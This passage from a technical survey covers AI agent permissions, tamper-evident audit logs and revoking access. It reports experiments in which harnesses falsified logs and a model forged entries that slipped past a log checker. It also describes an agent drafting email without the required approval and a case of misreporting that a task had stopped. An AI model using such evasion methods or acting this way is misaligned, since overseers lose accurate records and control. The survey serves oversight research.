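| Nobody wrote the entry | No | No | No | Yes, if it recorded the event |
| The entry was false from the start | No | No | No | Only if it observed the event itself |

Zhao proves that signatures and stored hashes can't show whether a log is missing entries. Suppose an agent's log lists two emails, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without permission and left it out of the log. The log and its signature are identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from the log alone which one happened.

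A violation is therefore easier to prove than to rule out. One unauthorised email disproves the firm's claim if the log of grants is complete. Supporting the claim requires an independent record that would have shown any unauthorised email. By producing one altered copy, an operator can show that somebody widened a policy, but showing that nobody did requires a record that covers every way to change it.

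An outside record may still leave the cause of a discrepancy unclear. In another of Zhao's constructed examples, a signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Giving the agent its own account would rule out the last explanation.

### Testing a log against a second record

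Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, measured how much a second record helps. They gave the coding harness aider a hash chain over its own log, then made it falsify the log in 28 runs. Half the false logs left out the model's reply, and the other half added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified every time, but a ledger kept outside the harness exposed all 28 false logs.

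The ledger records every message between the harness and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. A program compares it with the harness's log. If an event appears only in the ledger, the log omitted it. Log entries with no match in the ledger were invented or rewritten.

The most convincing test used 84 new runs, with all the comparison rules fixed beforehand. The program found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs, though it did find real gaps in some of them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, had dropped tool calls in 19 of its 28 runs. When a model sent several calls at once, SWE-agent rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. An auditor checking the log for attempts to exceed a permission would miss those calls.

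In an earlier test, the program found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when it used only the exceptions that the researchers had named in advance. They reduced the 37 to one by adding exceptions after seeing the logs, so the later test is stronger evidence.

Dai and colleagues then gave a model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass the check. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence succeeded. After a one-line fix following the first round, a stricter version of the check stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. Someone attacking a fixed permission could look for similar gaps, so the comparison rules need maintenance.

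The harness can also pass false information to the model, which the ledger then records as a genuine message. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it. The ledger still revealed the change in all 11 runs in which a test failed, because it recorded the test program's exit code separately, whereas the messages alone would have shown only the false pass.

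The operator could rewrite the ledger, but the model's provider may hold another copy of the messages. In the 84 runs, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly. The provider's copies are therefore useful for checking what the model requested, but not what the harness then did. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so these runs don't show how well the comparison works for an agent that runs for a week.

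None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three keep append-only logs, but each framework writes its own.

### Has the agent itself changed?

A grant can also become unsafe because the agent has changed since somebody approved it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes storing a hash of the agent's definition when an organisation registers it. At the start of each task, a policy engine outside the agent computes the hash again. If the two hashes differ, the agent can't start. After a legitimate change, such as a new prompt or tool, the organisation must register the agent again.

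Checking a hash of an agent's definition at the start of a task would reveal that the agent had added a publishing tool to its definition, but would miss changes made during the task. The hash also covers only what somebody included in it. A provider could replace a hosted model without changing its name, and notes in memory files could alter the agent's behaviour without changing its definition. Hashing the memory wouldn't help much, because it is supposed to change. The proposal is conceptual, and Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments.

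They also suggest recording the policy's version at every step. An investigator could then rerun the policy engine on each call under the rules that applied at the time. If the log shows that the harness allowed an upload under version 8 of the policy, but version 8 forbids it, either the harness failed to apply the policy or somebody changed the log.

### Proposals and standards

Nian and colleagues grade a log's integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Aegis, a program by some of the same researchers, reaches the top level by checking each tool call before it runs and writing a signed, hash-chained record. This added 8.3 milliseconds to a typical call, including the policy check and a network round trip. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder took about 48 microseconds for a typical event, compared with 20 for plain logging. These delays are not much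 of a reason to leave out signed records. But even a signed log protects only the events it records, and Nian and colleagues have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

Several proposals for common formats are under discussion:

- Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, specifies a log format with a hash chain and optional signatures.
- Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, ties each signed record to the exact request that the agent sent, which would fill the gap in AIMS's minimum fields.
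- Kühlewind and Birkholz have users, agents and outside services each keep records, linked by a shared identifier, and add an independent auditing service.

The last of these comes closest to what the experiments support, because a service's own records can expose what an agent left out. It still fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if every party colludes. All three are individual drafts with no formal standing at the IETF. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a meeting on the subject, which the IETF declined in July 2026.

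Article 12 of the EU AI Act will also require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. Zhao points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to build the logging and deployers to protect it from tampering. When several agents work together, it makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the agents' logs consistent.

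### Finding out too late

A log doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Suppose a program checks the upgrading agent's policy against its recorded hash once an hour. An unauthorised change could go unnoticed for almost an hour, during which an agent that makes a call every five seconds could make about 700 calls. If one of those calls publishes a package, strangers may have installed it before the program raises an alarm.

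An operator can detect a change sooner by making the harness check the policy's hash before every risky call. If the harness accepts only policies that an outside witness has already recorded, an unrecorded change has no effect on the calls it checks, so the log helps prevent misuse as well as reveal it. The check doesn't help if the agent can bypass the harness, or if a person approved the wrong change and the witness recorded it.

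Detailed logs also create a privacy risk, since they may contain customers' messages, confidential code and passwords that an agent printed by mistake. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest putting only a hash in the shared log and storing the content elsewhere under tighter control. The entry still shows that something happened at a certain time. Someone can also guess short, predictable content by hashing likely values until one matches, unless the recorder adds a random secret to the content before hashing it.

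Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event under its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive just three keys. But anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read everything in it. Destroying the batch key makes the content unreadable without breaking the hash chain, which helps when someone has a right to have their data deleted, though whether this counts as deletion is a legal question.

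Someone also has to look at the log, and even a close reading can miss an alteration. When Dai and colleagues gave three models logs with one careful alteration, two of the models noticed about half the altered logs. The third noticed 85%, but also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, noticed 37%.

Structured records are much easier to search than plain-text logs. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain-text log for the safety check that had examined a harmful action. They got 79 matches, only one of them correct. Searching structured records by field returned only the correct match. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because the comparison was with a basic log rather than a mature commercial system.

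Permission changes are easier to watch than an agent's work as a whole. The upgrading agent might make hundreds of calls in a day, but its policy should rarely change. A program can match each change to a signed approval and alert a person if there isn't one. Someone other than the approver can review the few approved changes that widen access.

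## How can a fixed permission be corrected or withdrawn?

If nobody can change a policy, its mistakes are permanent. Suppose the upgrading agent's policy allows one package registry, at a fixed address. The registry moves to a new address, its owners let the old one lapse, and a stranger buys it. The agent now downloads packages from the stranger, as the policy allows. Somebody has to be able to correct the address, but an attacker who tricks that person or steals their password can use the same power to change it to a malicious one.

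### Easy to narrow, hard to widen

Many of the designs described so far imply an asymmetric rule:

- The agent can only narrow its own permissions.
- An authorised person can narrow them at any time, even in the middle of a task.
- Widening them takes a fresh grant, which an authorised person makes somewhere the agent can't reach.

A company can let anyone on the team narrow an agent's permissions but let only two or three people widen them. This makes sense because people complain when overly narrow permissions stop their work, but they may not notice overly wide ones until the damage is done, since everything keeps working.

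Narrowing a permission can still cause harm. An agent that loses access halfway through an upgrade may leave the project with old and new packages that don't work together. Stopping an agent that runs a nightly security scan is harmful in itself, and an attacker might try to make that happen.

Some products already follow parts of the rule. In Claude Code, a user can add a rule during a session that denies a whole tool, and Anthropic says this blocks the tool starting with the agent's next tool call. On Enterprise plans, at least one setting in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, takes the most restrictive value set at any layer, so an employee's role can't loosen it.

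*The Agent Access Model*, a proposal by Silverlock published by the network company Cloudflare, is stricter. Even an authorised person can't widen a running task's permissions. If the work needs more access, that person authorises a new task, which starts in a fresh isolated environment. Sensitive data can move into the new task only if the task starts with restrictions that suit the data.

Having to start a new task to get more access is inconvenient, but there is a good argument for it. An agent that asks for more access halfway through a job may be doing so because of hostile text it read. If the user agrees, the agent gets the new permission while that text is still in its prompt. A new task avoids this, provided nobody copies the old conversation into it. Silverlock reports no tests, and Cloudflare sells the kind of network controls that the design relies on.

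### Ways to withdraw a permission

The simplest method is expiry. A token contains an end time, after which the server refuses it, so nobody has to act to end the permission. Cowork's cloud sessions use tokens that expire within hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. Expiry alone can't end a permission early, though, and an agent with very short-lived tokens has to keep renewing them.

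An issuer can withdraw a token early by adding its identifier to a published revocation list. Each server downloads the list and refuses any token on it, but a server that misses an update can still accept a cancelled token. Websites' security certificates have had this problem for years, because browsers often accepted a certificate when they couldn't check its status. Partly for this reason, browser makers and certificate issuers agreed in 2025 to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by 2029.

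A server can also check the grant with a central service on every call. Withdrawal then takes effect almost at once, but the agent has to stop if the service goes down. The checks add little delay. At the Open Agent Passport's 53 milliseconds per decision, an agent making 20 calls a minute would lose about one second per minute.

Capabilities can also be withdrawn, though this looks harder because the holder has the reference itself and can copy it. In a method from David Redell's 1974 doctoral thesis, the owner gives the recipient a reference to an intermediary, which passes requests on to the resource. To withdraw the permission, the owner switches off the intermediary. This disables every copy at once, because they all lead to the same intermediary. Miller, Yee and Shapiro used this construction to answer the common belief that capabilities can't be revoked.

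The owner can also set up a separate intermediary for each recipient. For example, a harness could give each subagent its own route to the package registry, then close one route without affecting the others. Cowork's connectors, which link the agent to online accounts, work in a similar way. Anthropic's servers hold the access tokens and make the calls, and the tokens never enter the environment where the agent runs its code, so disconnecting an account should leave the agent with no copy of its token.

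The operating system kernel seL4 makes withdrawal a basic operation. The kernel stores every capability and records which one it came from. When a program calls revoke on a capability, the kernel deletes everything derived from it, at any depth, and the caller keeps the original. seL4's developers have proved that the kernel's code matches its specification, which includes revoke. Revocation depends on one kernel tracking every copy, so it can't revoke a token that someone has sent to another machine.

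With Linux's Landlock, a process can apply a ruleset only to itself, so an operator who wants to tighten a running agent's file access has to stop the process and start a new one, unless a supervisor like Sandlock's already controls it. Changing an ordinary file permission doesn't affect files that the process already has open.

### How many calls get through?

To save time, a harness or server often stores the answer to a permission check and reuses it for a while. If an agent makes *r* calls a minute and the checking program reuses an answer for *d* minutes, then up to

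*r × d*

calls can get through after someone withdraws the permission. At 20 calls a minute, with answers stored for five minutes, that is 100 calls. The average is about 50 if withdrawals fall at random within the five minutes.

When more than one component stores permission answers, the delays before a withdrawal takes effect can add up. Suppose the policy service and the harness each keep answers for five minutes. The harness might ask just before the service's answer expires, receive the old "yes", and reuse it for five more minutes. The agent could then keep acting for up to ten minutes after the withdrawal, enough for 200 calls at 20 calls a minute. A parent and four subagents, each working at that rate, could make 1,000 calls in that time.

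| Method | Calls that could get through at 20 a minute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token that expires after an hour | 1,200 | Nobody can end it sooner |
| Revocation list fetched every ten minutes | 200 | A server that misses an update accepts cancelled tokens |
| Check with answers stored for five minutes | 100 | Several stores in a row add their delays |
| Check on every call | Those already under way | Work stops if the service is down |
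| Revocable intermediary | Those already under way | Does nothing about a direct route to the resource |
| seL4's revoke | None once it has finished | Covers one machine |

Counting calls can mislead, because a single call can publish a malicious package. A harness can reasonably reuse stored permission answers for calls that read files, but it should check again before each call that publishes, pays or deletes.

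The delay in checking may also matter less than the delay in noticing a problem. If the developer takes an hour to notice, the agent makes 1,200 calls before anyone withdraws the permission, and the stored answer allows only 100 more.

### Subagents and copies that still hold tokens

Withdrawing a parent agent's permission does not affect a subagent's token unless the server can connect the two. Every derived macaroon carries the identifier of the original, so the registry can cancel them all by rejecting that identifier, but this also cancels the developer's own macaroon. To let the registry cancel a single subagent's macaroon, the harness must add a condition to it in advance, such as "only while grant 12 is active", which the registry checks on each request. With signed chains, the server receives every link, so it can reject any chain that contains a cancelled token.

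If the server refuses a token, this also stops any restored copy of the agent that uses that token, whereas an authority epoch stops only copies that check the epoch.

Silverlock describes how to narrow permissions for a whole run at once. Each change gets a new version number, and every component that enforces the policy has to stop using the old version, clear its stored answers and confirm. The harness cancels unfinished work or lets it finish, and the network closes open connections or checks them again. The design is for automatic narrowing when an agent is about to read sensitive data, which the harness holds back until every component has confirmed. A person who withdraws a permission shouldn't have to wait for the slowest component, so it would be better to cut off any part of the run that hasn't confirmed within a few seconds.

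For the upgrading agent, a complete withdrawal of registry access might go like this:

1. Tell the issuer to stop renewing the agent's tokens.
2. Have the registry refuse the tokens that already exist.
3. Cancel waiting calls, and stop the subagents and background commands.
4. Close the connections that are still open.
5. Delete any scheduled task that would start the job again.
6. Try an old token and confirm that the registry refuses it.

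If step 2 is done before step 1, the agent may get a new token just after the registry cancels the old one. In step 3, the operator should check the processes directly, because Claude Code once reported in testing that it had stopped a task that was still running.

Withdrawing a permission does not erase what the agent has already read. Silverlock gives the example of an agent that serves two colleagues, Alice and Bob, and answers Bob from a stored result that only Alice may see. The same problem can arise when one person's access changes. If Alice loses access to the revenue figures on Tuesday, an agent that saved a summary on Monday can still quote it. Somebody has to delete the summary separately, or the software has to record which permission each saved item depended on.

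### What users can take back in practice

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users, not only developers, influence an agent's permissions. They began with 30 and excluded nine as out of scope. Of the 21, eight had passed peer review, 12 were preprints, and one was an open-source program without a paper.

Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it. These six include Progent and AC4A. Two of the others, IsolateGPT and MiniScope, allow changes only between sessions, which is little help to a user who spots a mistake during a long session. Two systems outside the six update their policies based on which actions the user allows or denies, but the user can't prevent or undo these updates, so one hurried click could decide many later cases.

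The survey also found no system with formally verified enforcement code, although eleven define their policies formally and two include a formal analysis of their design. Michael and Roesner argue that verifying this code would be worth the effort because it is a small part of an agent. The developers of seL4 verified an entire kernel, which suggests that this argument is right.

The count of six probably makes the problem look harder than it is. Research prototypes often lack a settings menu because they were built to study something else, and adding a way to edit the policy may be easy. The count does reflect where researchers have put their effort. Twelve of the systems try to reduce the work of setting permissions, and 12 enforce permissions deterministically, meaning without letting a language model decide. No system does both and also states its policies formally.

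Michael and Roesner then tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They gave each chatbot access to a test email account and each desktop agent access to a folder, and asked for tasks that needed that access. They then withdrew the access and asked again to see whether the agent failed. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings to test.

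The commercial agents were generally better than the research systems at letting users change their minds. Claude Cowork was the clearest exception. Once a session had permission to read or delete files in a folder, the user couldn't withdraw it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the history and kept it when reopened. The only remedies the researchers found were the operating system's controls, where available, and uninstalling the app.

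In the Claude chatbot, testers set the tool for drafting emails to "Needs approval", but the agent created a draft without asking. The browser's log marked the call as needing no approval. The testers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and told Anthropic on July 2. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to require approval for every draft.

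ChatGPT's chat mode had the opposite fault of asking for approval for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, ChatGPT opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required.

### Do those findings still hold?

The Cowork finding is partly out of date. Anthropic (2026) added a way to delete Cowork sessions on June 23, a few weeks after the tests. That doesn't help someone who wants to keep a session and withdraw only its access to the folder. According to the same release notes, since June 5, disconnecting a built-in connector signs it out and keeps it disconnected after a restart. Apparently, a disconnected account could previously reconnect.

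In a larger change on October 6, new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans began running on Anthropic's servers, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. These tasks can reach a connected folder only while the desktop app is open on the user's computer, so closing the app temporarily cuts off their access. Tasks that started on the user's computer before that date stay there and may still behave as the survey described.

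According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Cowork checks the user's permissions before each use of a local file. If the user can remove a folder from those permissions, the removal should take effect the next time Cowork tries to use a file. But in late November 2026, Anthropic's main help pages for Cowork described connecting folders and advised users to review the access they had given, without explaining how to disconnect a folder. It is therefore unclear whether a user can now withdraw access to a single folder.

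Anthropic has since documented the chatbot behaviour that surprised the researchers. *Get started with Claude Cowork* states that in Auto mode, a tool set to "Needs approval" runs without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky. Users can switch to Manual mode, where the agent asks. Anthropic is gradually releasing a new setting, "Always ask", which is meant to apply in every mode.

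Users now have the choice they lacked in June, but "Needs approval" is still a misleading name for what happens in Auto mode, which is becoming the default on most plans. Anthropic also warns that "Always ask" covers only the chosen tool, so the agent may get the same information through another one. The findings about ChatGPT date from the same weeks in early summer and may also be out of date.

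### Should permissions change during a task?

The best argument for adjusting permissions continuously is that nobody knows at the start what an agent will need. Wu, Yang and colleagues point out in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that a phone app can list its needs when the user installs it, whereas an agent works out its needs as it goes. For example, the upgrading agent might discover that one package has moved to a second registry, and under a fixed policy it would have to stop and report this.

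Drawing on research on organisations, Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that fixed checks suit stable conditions, while uncertain work needs people who can step in when something unexpected happens. They also want stricter control over irreversible actions, which is a useful limit on the argument for flexibility. For example, letting an agent read from a second registry is a much smaller decision than letting it publish to one.

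Systems usually adjust permissions by asking the user, which works badly when it happens often. At 20 calls a minute, a prompt for each call would interrupt the user every three seconds. Silverlock recalls Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that people clicked without reading. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which people overwhelmed by prompts granted more than they should have.

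Approval fatigue increases as agents improve. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a developer sees 100 requests a day, a harmful one arrives about once every two working weeks. After roughly a thousand harmless requests, hardly anyone would still be reading carefully.

Wu and colleagues propose predicting the user's answer instead. They asked 205 people about sharing data in invented situations and built a model that matched 85.1% of their decisions, and 94.4% of those where it was confident. With no record of a person's earlier choices, it matched 66.9%. An error rate of about 15% may be tolerable for a seat preference on a flight but not for a bank account. The participants often granted too much or too little, so a perfect copy of their choices would include their mistakes. A system that predicts permissions also needs a good way to correct them, but Michael and Roesner do not count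 this system among the six.

A better remedy is to ask people for fewer, broader decisions. In Silverlock's model, a person approves a template for a kind of task, such as "upgrade packages from this registry", and the agent works within it without prompts, except for risky actions, which need individual approval. These approvals never widen the template. Afterwards, software compares the template with what agents did. If many successful runs never used a permission, the software proposes removing that permission. If work keeps failing because the same action is refused, it proposes a wider template, and the person responsible for the policy decides. Changes apply only to later tasks.

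Silverlock acknowledges that this review needs some scepticism. An attacker can make an agent repeat a forbidden request until the request looks routine, and a permission that nobody has used for months may be the one needed to recover from a failure.

Emergencies are harder to handle with fixed permissions. Suppose someone is exploiting a flaw in the team's own package overnight, and the upgrading agent has a repair ready but its policy forbids publishing. Many hospitals let doctors override the usual limits on access to patient records in an emergency, and log each override for later review. The team could prepare a similar emergency grant in advance. An on-call engineer could activate it for one package for an hour, and everyone on the team would get an alert.

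The agent must not be able to activate it, because hostile text can easily claim that there is an emergency.

Attackers can target any power to change a policy, and tired operators can make mistakes with it. To reduce these risks, a system can require two people to approve a change that widens permissions, and delay the change by, say, a day so that anyone on the team can cancel it. Changes that narrow permissions need neither safeguard, so withdrawals aren't slowed down. An emergency grant has to skip the delay, so it should cover as little as possible.

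For most jobs, the sensible default is to keep the upper limit on an agent's permissions fixed during a task and revise it between tasks. This occasionally requires a restart, which is a minor disruption for an agent that can save its work in a file. The approach suits open-ended work, such as finding the cause of an outage, less well. For that work, it is better to start with broad permission to read and almost none to write than to approve each new system as the agent reaches it. The agent must also be prevented from sending what it reads outside the company.

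### Permissions that nobody can withdraw

A grant that can't be withdrawn can be useful when the recipient has reason to distrust the giver. An auditor's right to read an agent's log does little good if the operator can cancel it on the day an investigation starts. Claude Code gives the agent a small grant of this kind. Users can deny the agent any tool except EndConversation, which Anthropic doesn't let a deny rule remove while any other tool remains. Neither grant is very dangerous, because they only let the auditor read the log and the agent end the conversation.

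Grants that allow spending are riskier. The DAO was an investment fund that ran in 2016 as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Investors contributed ether, Ethereum's currency, and the program alone determined how money could leave. Nobody could rewrite it, so investors didn't have to trust a manager to follow the rules. People still write such programs for this reason.

In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the program to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. The developers could see the flaw but couldn't fix it. Most of Ethereum's users eventually agreed to change the blockchain itself so that investors could recover their money. Others refused, arguing that the rules were supposed to be final, and kept the original chain running as Ethereum Classic.

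An operator who gives an agent an irrevocable permission can't count on being rescued if something goes wrong. The only protection is to limit the permission before granting it. If an unalterable program lets an agent spend up to $50 a week for one year, the operator can lose at most $2,600 (52 × $50), whatever goes wrong with the agent. With neither an end date nor a cap on total spending, the only limit on the loss is the account balance.
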